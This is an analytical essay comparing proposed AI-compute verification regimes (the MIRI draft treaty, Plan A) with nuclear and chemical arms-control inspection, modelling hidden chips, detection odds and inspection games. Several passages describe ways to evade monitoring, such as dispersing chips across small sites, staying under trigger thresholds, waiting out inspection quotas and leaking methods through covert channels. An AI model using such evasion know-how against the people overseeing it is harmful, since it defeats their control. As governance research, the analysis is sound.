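| H100-equivalents at one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering sites this large |
|---|---|---|
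| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The IAEA's detection goals for plutonium and uranium follow the same logic. Except at the largest sites, authorities would register each group of chips about when it could first cross the line. A model that just crossed the line would probably not be a superintelligence, so the real breakout time should be longer. But the two-year target for the smallest groups conflicts with the treaty text, which requires every covered group to be registered within 120 days.

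Different detection methods suit sites of different sizes. One H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts for the chips alone. Satellites can see the substations and waste heat of sites that size. Inspectors might also visit every aluminium smelter in case one has become a data centre, since smelters have a plausible reason for using so much power. For smaller sites, authorities would rely more on sales records, interviews with technicians, and whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum. Police could also pose as chip dealers. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

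Outsiders already do some of this work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power and computing capacity of the largest AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official accounts of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with satellite images and found inconsistencies. Even public announcements by companies with no treaty to evade therefore need independent checks.

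If suspicion remains, a party can request a challenge inspection. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours, far less than the five days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

### A veto for the suspect

The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it replaces the convention's "red light" procedure with a "green light" one, in which an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council. The council's first members are the United States and China, and the draft makes no exception for a member that is itself the suspect. If the United States suspected a site in China, China could block the inspection.

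Each of the two powers also gathers its own intelligence and receives everything the treaty's technical staff collect. If either finds credible evidence of a project to build a superintelligence, it can take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. It would normally try sanctions or the UN Security Council first, but it doesn't need permission from the Executive Council, which reviews the action afterwards and would again need consensus to condemn it.

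This gives the two powers a dangerous way round the veto. A country that can't inspect a suspicious building might have to choose between tolerating it and bombing it. Under the draft, other parties are not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to obey that rule after a strike on its own territory.

### Limits on research

Counting chips doesn't stop people from finding ways to train better models with fewer of them. The draft therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, reduce the computing it needs, spread training over many small sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted.

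Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft cites as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had discovered it.

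This part of the draft comes closest to blanket surveillance. It covers few people and has a stated purpose, but it selects them for what they know rather than because anyone suspects them. Nuclear inspectors mostly track uranium, but an AI inspector would also have to track researchers, since a new idea can help a rival as much as a shipment of chips.

Most people would notice little of this. Nobody would monitor home computers, groups of chips below the limit or small training runs, although governments would make "reasonable efforts" to detect anyone combining small groups into a large one.

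The larger gap is in checking what existing models do. Scher and colleagues wrote that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't helping to design a superintelligence. In August 2025, they judged that models were not obviously capable enough for such help to matter much. That judgement is already becoming outdated, since *Introducing Plan A* describes coding agents quickly taking over in early 2026.

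### Plan A's audited data centres

Plan A would also start with the chips. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that *Introducing Plan A* calls "whitesites". Companies would still train and sell models there, under a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. Each country could send auditors to the other's whitesites to check that the monitoring equipment was working, and to the chip factories to check that every new chip went to a whitesite.

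To find existing chips, the two governments would look for heavy electricity use and trace sales through chip makers' records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent of the total, leaving 1.5 per cent undetected. In a more detailed analysis, it considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, and gives an 80 per cent chance that this effort could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5 per cent figure is therefore fairly cautious, if American enforcement is also competent.

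Sales records are less reliable than this may suggest. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to show that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and intermediaries in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China. These findings partly support Plan A, since an outside researcher was able to trace some of the routes. But inspectors may not be able to use records made for customers and customs officers to find the building where a smuggled chip ended up.

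Plan A would make research public, which is its biggest difference from the MIRI draft. Governments could then see how close the leading companies are to a dangerous model, and dozens of other companies could catch up. Plan A would also slow the search for better algorithms and get most of its progress from adding chips, because a secret project can copy published methods but not chips.

Plan A exempts ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends this by arguing that training one frontier model would require linking about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. The largest training run so far on chips in scattered locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

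The plan would extend inspection beyond chips to a large part of industry. To keep either country from growing fast enough to crush the other, governments would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all parties would monitor heavily.

### Known data centres and hidden ones

Specialists in AI verification have described six largely independent layers of checking. One relies on security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, such as taps on the network cables. The other three depend on people, including whistleblowers.

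The first three layers can show whether a declaration is correct, but they work only on chips that inspectors have found. A tap on a cable in a declared data centre cannot detect chips in an undeclared warehouse. Checking that a declaration is complete depends mostly on the layers that involve people, and on satellites, electricity data and sales records. Much of the technical effort in both proposals therefore goes into preventing the kind of cheating that Iraq did inside its declared reactors, and much less would help to find undeclared sites like Tarmiya.

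Good monitoring of declared chips still helps indirectly, because a cheat who can't use them has to acquire, power and staff a second set. The six layers were designed for projects that use thousands of high-end chips. A secret effort on that scale needs suppliers, builders and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. If a breakthrough needed only a hundred chips and five people, far fewer people would know about it.

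### What 1.5 per cent of the world's chips could do

Suppose the world has 40 million H100-equivalents, a round number for illustration because the total changes every month. If inspectors find 98.5 per cent of them, 600,000 remain hidden. At the speed assumed in the MIRI timetable, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the hidden chips together perform about 6 × 10²⁰.

Developers seldom publish the compute behind their largest models. Suppose that a recent one took 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. If all the hidden chips could work together, they would need:

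*10²⁷ / (6 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days*

They could repeat the training run of gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, in a little over two hours. Even if only 0.1 per cent of the world's chips were hidden, the larger run would take less than ten months. By the time of the deal in the Plan A scenario, the stock of chips would be much bigger. The plan's median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could finish the same run in about eight days.

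A secret project on this scale could therefore train a model as large as today's best. The claim that it would need more than a decade is about reaching an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve AI so quickly that their owner gains a decisive advantage. That takes a long series of experiments and many AIs working as researchers, as well as one big training run. If progress depended only on compute, research that would occupy all the world's chips for two months would occupy 1.5 per cent of them for 11 years.

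The estimate is plausible but fragile. It depends on the deal starting early, about a year before AI can do all of a leading laboratory's coding. If the secret project begins with AIs that can already do most AI research, it has much less left to discover. The estimate also depends on better algorithms not reaching the project quickly.

A single site with 600,000 H100s would be conspicuous because the chips would draw about 420 megawatts, before any cooling. Spreading them over 600 sites of 1,000 chips each might hide them from satellites, but training one model across so many sites is far beyond what anyone has done publicly. Each site could still train a model that exceeds MIRI's ceiling in 12 days, so dispersal protects a guardian only if a rival needs a model much larger than that.

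### How chips differ from uranium

Both proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards, and most of the IAEA's tools have a rough counterpart for AI.

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stock lists and material balances | Register of chips | Chips come in whole units, so the count can be exact |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras, power meters, slower cables | They have to show how a chip is used as well as where it is |
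| Dust samples that reveal enrichment | Rerunning declared jobs | A chip keeps no lasting trace of the training it has done |
| Tracking ore and centrifuge parts | Monitoring chip factories and memory makers | The supply chain is very narrow |
| Significant quantity | FLOP ceiling and chip limit | The amount needed falls as algorithms improve |

The supply chain is the best part of the analogy. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the processors need. No comparable group controls the world's uranium. The main exception is China, which is developing its own supply chain and would be one of the inspected parties.

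The analogy is weaker because many businesses have good reasons to own AI chips, while few have a reason to own highly enriched uranium. Finding such uranium in an undeclared building is therefore strong evidence of a violation. Inspectors who found a thousand undeclared AI chips in an office block would have found a breach of the register, but they would still need to learn whether the owner was training a rival AI or running a customer service line. UNSCOM faced a similar question about the fermenters at Al Hakam.

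Copying weakens it further. Iran's enriched uranium can be in only so many places at once, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can make as many copies as they have storage for. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall published weights, so the MIRI draft bans training these models further by more than 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would have to find the chips to enforce even this ban.

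Plan A tries to keep new models inside the data centres by restricting outgoing connections and searching people for storage devices. These measures can contain a large model quite well, but they are much worse at containing ideas. If the only leak were a hidden channel carrying 1,000 bits a second, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to get out, while a ten-kilobyte description of a better training method would take 80 seconds.

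The third difference, falling compute needs, is the most serious. A bomb takes about as much uranium today as it did in the 1970s. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 3.7 × 10²². Sixteen undeclared H100s could train it in 27 days instead of two years.

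The same trend would erode Plan A's margin over hidden compute. When the deal began, inspectors would be watching about 66 times as much compute as they had missed. If the secret project received every improvement in algorithms, then within four years its 1.5 per cent could do as much as the other 98.5 per cent could on the day the deal began. Scher and colleagues add that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that algorithms could still improve a lot.

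Both proposals try to slow this down, but they differ on how long inspection should last. Plan A treats it as temporary. *Introducing Plan A* says that trustless agreements become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, and that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. The MIRI draft is meant to last for decades if necessary, so it needs the research ban to work for that long. A guardian with a permanent task would be nearer to MIRI's position, because it would have to keep inspecting after counting chips had lost most of its usefulness.

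### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that both proposals leave out important decisions. The MIRI draft leaves many technical definitions and monitoring methods to unwritten annexes. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. Scher and colleagues reply that the text is an example for negotiators to revise, and that the NPT also left the details of inspection to later agreements between the IAEA and each state.

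That resolves the complaint about the annexes but not the one about the veto. The FLOP and chip limits will probably have to fall as algorithms improve. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff can lower them at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it, so either country could keep the limits too high by refusing. Plan A is even vaguer about the rest of the world's governments, which would join as what *Introducing Plan A* calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

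A second objection is that much of the equipment doesn't exist. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features for chips to need two to five more years of development, and longer to reach the chips in use. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment for whitesites would take one or two years. One component is a method of proving that a rack's memory has been wiped. An early test of it apparently took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Supporters answer that removing storage drives from the racks could cut the time to under an hour. Cryptographic proofs could in principle show what a computation did without revealing the model, but in one small trial they took over a million times as long as the computation.

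The MIRI draft answers this objection better because its inspections wouldn't have to wait for the technology. They would begin in person, and chips that inspectors couldn't verify would stay off, so people who wanted to use those chips would have to do without them. If most of the world's AI services had to shut down until the technology was ready, governments would be under great pressure to accept weaker checks.

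The third objection concerns secrets. An inspector who reads a company's training code learns its most valuable methods, and one who reruns its jobs may also see its customers' private conversations. Under the MIRI draft, staff examine sensitive data under supervision and inspectors can't take any data away. Military data centres can have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring. But the technical staff must pass everything they receive, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. After UNSCOM, other countries would have reason to worry about what those governments might do with that information.

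Plan A publishes the research, which leaves fewer secrets for an inspector to steal. Critics object that publication also helps hidden projects. Plan A replies that a hidden project would still be short of chips, so it would benefit little from progress that comes from adding them. This argument works as long as the restrictions on algorithmic research hold. If someone discovers and publishes a method that needs very few chips, every hidden project will have access to it the same day.

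Others object that both schemes leave the world full of chips. If a deal collapsed, each country could use its declared data centres in an all-out race, as North Korea reprocessed its stored fuel after expelling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and their factories might extend breakout time to a decade or more. They would still keep the chips, because people benefit from using them and they expect inspection and the threat of force to be enough. Plan A makes that threat explicit with "mutually assured compute destruction", which presumably means each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal failed.

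Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that their treaty would help authoritarian governments, since it centralises chips and tracks researchers. They reply that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it might give unrivalled power to whoever first built an obedient superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people. This comparison favours the treaty if the race would end that way. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, because the monitoring of researchers would start at once.

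## What the cases share and where they differ

No government has adopted either of the AI agreements, so evidence about how inspection works in practice must come from older regimes. The table gives their record, with two additions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that had no inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts the American charge that Russia secretly tested a missile that the INF Treaty banned.

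| Case | What the party declared | What it hid, or inspectors missed | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Nothing that anyone could check | A secret weapons programme | Defectors | The treaty still has no inspectors |
| Iraq, nuclear, 1980s | Two reactors and their fuel | A large enrichment programme | Inspectors after a war, with a defector and foreign intelligence | Forced disarmament and the Additional Protocol |
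| Iraq, biological, 1991–95 | An animal feed factory | Anthrax and botulinum toxin | UNSCOM, from import records; a defector revealed the scale | UNSCOM destroyed the factory |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | No banned stocks | No stocks that anyone later found | The Iraq Survey Group, after the invasion | A war fought partly over missing weapons |
| North Korea, 1992 | 90 grams of plutonium | An unknown further amount | IAEA samples and American satellites | A freeze, then withdrawal and a bomb |
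| Iran, 2002–09 | Its older nuclear sites | Plants at Natanz and Fordow | Exiles and Western intelligence | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| Iran since 2021 | Its uranium stock and a plant at Isfahan | The number of centrifuges and, since 2025, the state of the uranium | Inspectors, who reported their own loss of knowledge | Air strikes and no access to the bombed plants |
| Russia, INF Treaty | Compliance | A banned missile, by the American account | American intelligence | The United States left the treaty |
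| Syria, chemical | 1,308 tonnes | Further weapons | Inspectors suspected it; a new government confirmed it | Lost voting rights, then renewed destruction |
| Russia, Novichok | Nearly 40,000 tonnes, all destroyed | A nerve agent programme, by the British account | British investigators, after a poisoning | New entries on the list of banned chemicals |
| New START | Missiles, bombers and warheads | No known large violation | – | Russia stopped inspections and the treaty expired |

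### Where states cheat and who finds out

Most of the serious cheating took place at undeclared sites. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq's 1990 order to build a bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel is arguably a counterexample, though war stopped the work.

This pattern is partly a success for routine inspection, because a state that expects inspectors to count its declared material has good reason to cheat somewhere else. A guardian that monitored declared data centres well should likewise expect rivals to operate elsewhere, so a clean record at those centres would be only weak evidence that no rival existed.

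There are exceptions. Iraq declared the Al Hakam factory but lied about its purpose, and North Korea understated what it had done at a declared nuclear centre. Inspectors exposed both lies largely on their own, because they could visit the sites and check the declarations against samples or purchase records. They did much worse where they had no right to enter, as with the uninspected buildings at Tuwaitha.

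The negotiators who wrote comprehensive safeguards in the early 1970s left this gap knowingly. Baker collects the reasons experts have suggested. Negotiators thought intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them, that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, that governments would refuse wider access, and that no good method existed for finding hidden plants. The first assumption failed in Iraq, and the others became less true over time. The hope that nobody could hide enough chips and engineers for a rival AI project resembles the assumption about fuel cycles, and could also become less true over time.

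Even a dishonest party's reports can help inspectors, because a detailed lie is easier to contradict than a vague one. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral. Syria told the IAEA that it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The Syrian agency also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, which the IAEA later judged to have been "very likely" an undeclared reactor.

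Outsiders provided the first lead in many of these cases. The main exception is North Korea, where the first lead came from the inspectors' own samples. Baker concludes that the IAEA has no adequate substitute for tips from national intelligence agencies when it looks for undeclared plants. But intelligence agencies were also responsible for the worst mistake in the table, in Iraq in 2003. Inspectors can also give a finding international credibility that a secretive agency with national loyalties cannot.

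### When access ends and what governments do next

Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Russia all ended inspections by withdrawing their cooperation, and none of the inspectorates could force them to resume. In November 2026 Western governments were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Replacing a lapsed agreement is also slow. When New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Nearly eight months later the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

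UNSCOM is a partial exception. It inspected an unwilling country for seven years, but only while the Security Council was prepared to back it with sanctions and force. Iran's consent to the extra inspections also outlasted the American withdrawal from the deal by almost three years. Consent can return suddenly, as it did when Syria's new government opened up a chemical weapons programme that its predecessor had concealed for a decade.

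Detection doesn't guarantee a response either. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more than it loses. He examined four possible consequences for the violator: hostile world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and military measures that go further. Four decades later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, described how to respond after detection as the fundamental compliance question in arms control.

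North Korea mostly suffered the first two kinds of consequence before it tested a bomb. The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty was the third kind, because it freed the United States to build the same class of missile. That remedy works between countries that can match each other's weapons, but it would not work against a rival superintelligence that had already overpowered the guardian. The guardian would therefore have to respond before the rival was fully built.

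Some detections did lead to effective action. UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam, and UN inspectors supervised the destruction of Iraq's Al Samud II missiles in 2003. In both cases the inspectors had identified what to destroy and where it was, and Iraq faced heavy outside pressure. The invasion a few weeks later shows the opposite danger of responding to weapons that nobody had detected.

### Systems with no known failures

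Baker compared the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control with the weaker ones they replaced. The strongest were safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF, START and New START treaties, and the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. None of these had a known major failure, but the weaker systems failed several times. Comprehensive safeguards on their own missed secret nuclear plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea.

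The comparison is encouraging, but few states have tested the stronger systems. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued nuclear weapons with the Additional Protocol in place. Inspectors detected undeclared nuclear work there, but it is unclear how long after the work took place. If a system has caught all of three known violations, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, because a system with that rate would catch three out of three about 5 per cent of the time.

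Later events do not clearly contradict this record. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol before inspectors lost track of its centrifuges, and Russia had refused inspections before it perhaps exceeded the New START limit in 2024, so neither case shows a working system failing. But both of these strong systems worked only as long as the inspected government allowed them to, and a count of missed violations does not capture that weakness.

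The monitoring system faces a more direct challenge. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The sensors had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the network, said both were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which it can identify a nuclear test, and it could not determine their cause from this data alone. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that Norwegian seismologists found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

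American officials say that China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang reports that in hard rock this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. Inspectors could look for radioactive traces, but the treaty that would let them do so is not in force. Even if it were, Baker notes, at least 30 of the 51 members of its council would have to approve the visit. If the accusation is true, the network recorded a violation but could not identify it as one. That would probably not be a major failure by Baker's standard, because such a small test has limited military value. But a guardian could easily face the same ambiguity over a building that used slightly too much electricity.

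A more general problem is that nobody can count the violations that nobody has discovered. Amrom Katz, an American reconnaissance specialist whom Everard quotes in *Arms Control Discourse*, put it this way: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Suppose inspectors catch a share *d* of violations, and a share *r* of those they miss come to light later by other means. The success rate that historians see is:

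*d* / [*d* + (1 − *d*)*r*]

Inspectors who catch half of all violations will appear to have caught 91 per cent if one in ten of the rest comes to light, but only 56 per cent if eight in ten do. Wars, defections and changes of government have had more time to expose what older systems missed, so part of the difference Baker found may come from the systems' age.

Baker gives good reasons to think the bias is modest for nuclear weapons. States that build a bomb usually want others to know, since a secret bomb deters nobody. New governments in South Africa and Brazil also revealed old programmes. A rival AI project might reveal itself when it succeeded, but by then the guardian would have no use for the information.

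Baker also observes that each of the strongest systems followed a weaker one. Governments wrote the Additional Protocol largely because Iraq had come so close to building a nuclear bomb. A guardian might not survive the failure that would show it how to improve, so it would have to learn from failures elsewhere or from trial inspections.

### Inspections without an accuser

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a strong right to request a challenge inspection, but none has used it. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) proposes that certain anomalies in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to request one.

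The proposal came out of an online research event that a centre at Uppsala University ran in April 2026. Participants worked with a database of 99 verification mechanisms in arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who count 33 treaties in the database, found that in treaties between two countries, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of the mechanisms. In treaties with more members, an international institution carries out the verification in 47 per cent, presumably because hundreds of countries cannot easily organise visits to one another. Institutions also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other.

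A second team, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), studied the same 99 mechanisms in *Who Watches?* and found that institutions carry out nine of the 13 that deal with challenges, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. So about 43 per cent of institutional mechanisms include a challenge, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Governments seem to prefer a neutral body for the most hostile kind of inspection.

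These figures describe what treaties allow, not how well the inspections worked. A right that nobody has used counts the same as one that inspectors use every week. The findings are therefore better evidence about what governments will sign than about which inspections detect violations.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous monitoring the main layer of an AI inspectorate, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit top-tier facilities routinely, and other places after an anomaly or at a member's request. Anomalies would trigger visits automatically, by formula, so nobody would have to make an accusation or take the blame for a mistaken one. The automatic trigger is meant for cases like Syria, where a powerful ally protects the suspect and other governments hesitate to accuse it. It would also help in the many cases with no such ally,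 since governments have avoided challenges for other reasons, including the embarrassment of finding nothing.

But somebody still has to set the formula. A government that could no longer veto individual inspections would have more reason to fight over the threshold, and a cheat who learned the threshold could stay just below it.

### A hundred needless visits

An automatic trigger will sometimes go off at an innocent site. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes two errors an inspector can make: raising an alarm about someone who is obeying the law, and raising none about someone who is breaking it. Suppose a guardian checks 10,000 declared sites, all of them honest, with a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent:

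*10,000 × 0.01 = 100 needless intrusions in each round*

Monthly checks would produce 1,200 false alarms a year. Even if one of the sites did hide a rival project, and the test flagged it nine times in ten, any given alarm would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being real.

The guardian could make the test less sensitive, but it would then miss more rivals. If the readings from honest and dishonest sites follow bell curves of the same width, cutting the false alarms from 100 to one would reduce the chance of flagging a real project from 90 per cent to about 46 per cent.

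A better approach is to check in stages. Baker compares this to pooled testing in epidemiology, in which laboratories screen many people cheaply and carefully test only the suspicious cases. If the guardian followed each alarm with an independent check that cleared nine innocent sites in ten, about ten needless visits would remain. The guardian would also miss some real violations, since two checks that each catch 90 per cent of them catch only 81 per cent together. The second check has to use different evidence, because if a hospital's unusual power use triggered the alarm, measuring it again would not clear the hospital.

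A hundred unnecessary visits might be tolerable if they were brief, routine and confidential, but much less so if each one shut down a data centre. If the guardian responded to alarms with force instead of inspections, a 1 per cent error rate would be indefensible.

### Detection before breakout

The time available matters as much as the quality of the inspections. Suppose inspectors discover a hidden project at a steady average rate of λ per month, regardless of how long it has been running. The chance that the project stays hidden for *T* months is e^(−λ*T*), where e is about 2.718. If *T* is the breakout time, the chance of detecting the project before it finishes is:

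*1 − e^(−λT)*

At a discovery rate (λ) of 0.2 per month, inspectors have about a 91 per cent chance of catching a project that needs twelve months, but only an 18 per cent chance of catching one that needs a single month. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching the one-month project, they would need a discovery rate of 3 per month, 15 times as high.

Detection must also leave time to act. If a response takes *R* months, only *T* − *R* months remain for detection. A guardian that needed three months to confirm its evidence and stop the twelve-month project would have an 83 per cent chance of detecting it in time, instead of 91 per cent. If the response took as long as the breakout, detection would come too late however good the inspectors were, and in North Korea the response took more than a decade.

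The formula is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that detection depends only on chance and time. Inspectors in Iraq had about nine years and still failed, because they were not looking for that kind of plant. If there is an even chance that a rival has found a method the guardian can't detect, the chance of catching a twelve-month project falls to about 45 per cent, and no amount of extra time can raise it above 50. A guardian would therefore benefit from using several unrelated sources of evidence, even if each one was weak.

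### Why inspectors randomise

The discussion so far has assumed a passive violator, but a real one would adapt to the inspections. Game theorists began to study this problem in the early 1960s with Cold War agreements in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015).

In the simplest inspection game, an inspector decides whether to inspect and the other party decides whether to cheat. If the inspector always inspects, the other party obeys and the inspections waste money. But if the inspector then stops, the other party cheats. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium each acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

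Say that undetected cheating is worth 1 to the party and that getting caught costs it *b*. If the inspector comes with probability *p* and always finds the violation, the party's expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*) − *pb*. Cheating stops paying when:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *b*)

If the penalty equals the prize, deterrence requires a 50 per cent chance of inspection. The required chance falls to 10 per cent when the penalty is nine times the prize, and to 1 per cent when it is 99 times the prize. Severe penalties can therefore replace much of the inspection, provided the party believes they will be imposed.

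The model also implies that, in equilibrium, the frequency of cheating depends on what an inspection costs and how much harm it prevents, not on the penalty. When the penalty rises, the inspector inspects less often, and the two effects cancel, so cheating remains as common as before.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that if an inspector commits to an announced random schedule, the other party will obey for as long as any inspections remain. But the result depends on the details of the model. *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a version in which the inspector also moves first, and finds that stronger incentives for the inspector to enforce the law lead to more violations.

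Von Stengel's condition about remaining inspections matters for any treaty with a quota, because a party that can count the visits can wait until the inspector has used them up. The results below use his formula to give the value of cheating once in a year of twelve monthly periods, as a share of the prize, if both sides play as well as they can.

| Inspections in the year | Penalty equal to the prize | Penalty nine times the prize |
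|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52% |
| 2 | 70% | 22% |
| 3 | 55% | 7% |
| 4 | 42% | 1% |

Four visits make cheating almost worthless if the penalty is severe, but cheating remains attractive if the penalty only equals the gain. This assumes that an inspector who comes in the right month always finds the violation, and the record gives little reason to expect that at an undeclared site.

A guardian may have to deter people who expect a superintelligence to bring enormous power or to save the world, and who may regard any ordinary punishment as small by comparison. When the penalty is only a tiny fraction of the expected gain, *b* approaches zero and the necessary inspection rate approaches 100 per cent. Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, similarly found that a defender facing terrorists will probably have to inspect every container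 unless it imposes high retaliation costs. Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling credible retaliation threats in deterring the smuggling of nuclear weapons*, reply that an attacker may not believe a retaliation threat announced in advance, in which case partial inspection may fail anyway.

A guardian could make cheating less attractive by making success less likely instead of punishing failure more harshly. If a rival had only a small chance of finishing before the guardian stopped it, the expected prize would shrink. But that chance would still depend on how well the guardian detects cheating and how long a breakout takes.

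### When smaller sites start to matter

If compute needs keep falling threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after a year a rival can do the same work with a third of the chips, or keep all its chips and finish in a third of the time.

Suppose a guardian starts with 10,000 sites large enough to finish a dangerous project in twelve months, and there are three times as many sites at a third of that size, nine times as many at a ninth, and so on. This size distribution is a guess, but not an extravagant one. In the next table, the error rate stays at 1 per cent and the discovery rate at 0.2 per month.

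| Years later | Sites that could finish in twelve months | False alarms per round | Breakout time at a site of the original size | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 12 months | 91% |
| 1 | 30,000 | 300 | 4 months | 55% |
| 2 | 90,000 | 900 | 6 weeks | 23% |
| 3 | 270,000 | 2,700 | 2 weeks | 9% |

Even this is too favorable to the guardian, because keeping the discovery rate at 0.2 would mean watching 27 times as many sites as closely as before. The trend may well slow down, and a ban on research into better algorithms might slow it further. But a guardian with a permanent task needs a plan in case the trend doesn't slow.

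Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for that case in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They still think governments could verify rules about data centres within a few years, given a serious effort to build and install the equipment. This is good evidence that small declared sites are manageable, but much weaker evidence about undeclared ones. The methods they favour need the owner's cooperation, and they consider outside observation of limited use for learning what computers are doing.

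The rules would also need constant revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of six to 24 months. Each time the guardian lowered its threshold, it would have to inspect people who had never agreed to it, starting with small companies and university departments and then perhaps anyone with a powerful computer at home.

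Bounded inspection can handle many sites if occasional visits are enough, and a short breakout time if there are only a few sites to monitor continuously. Falling compute needs could rule out both approaches. If an ordinary office could complete a dangerous project in two weeks, a guardian that relied on inspection alone would have to watch nearly every office nearly all the time, which would amount to blanket surveillance.

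## What changes when the inspector is a superintelligence

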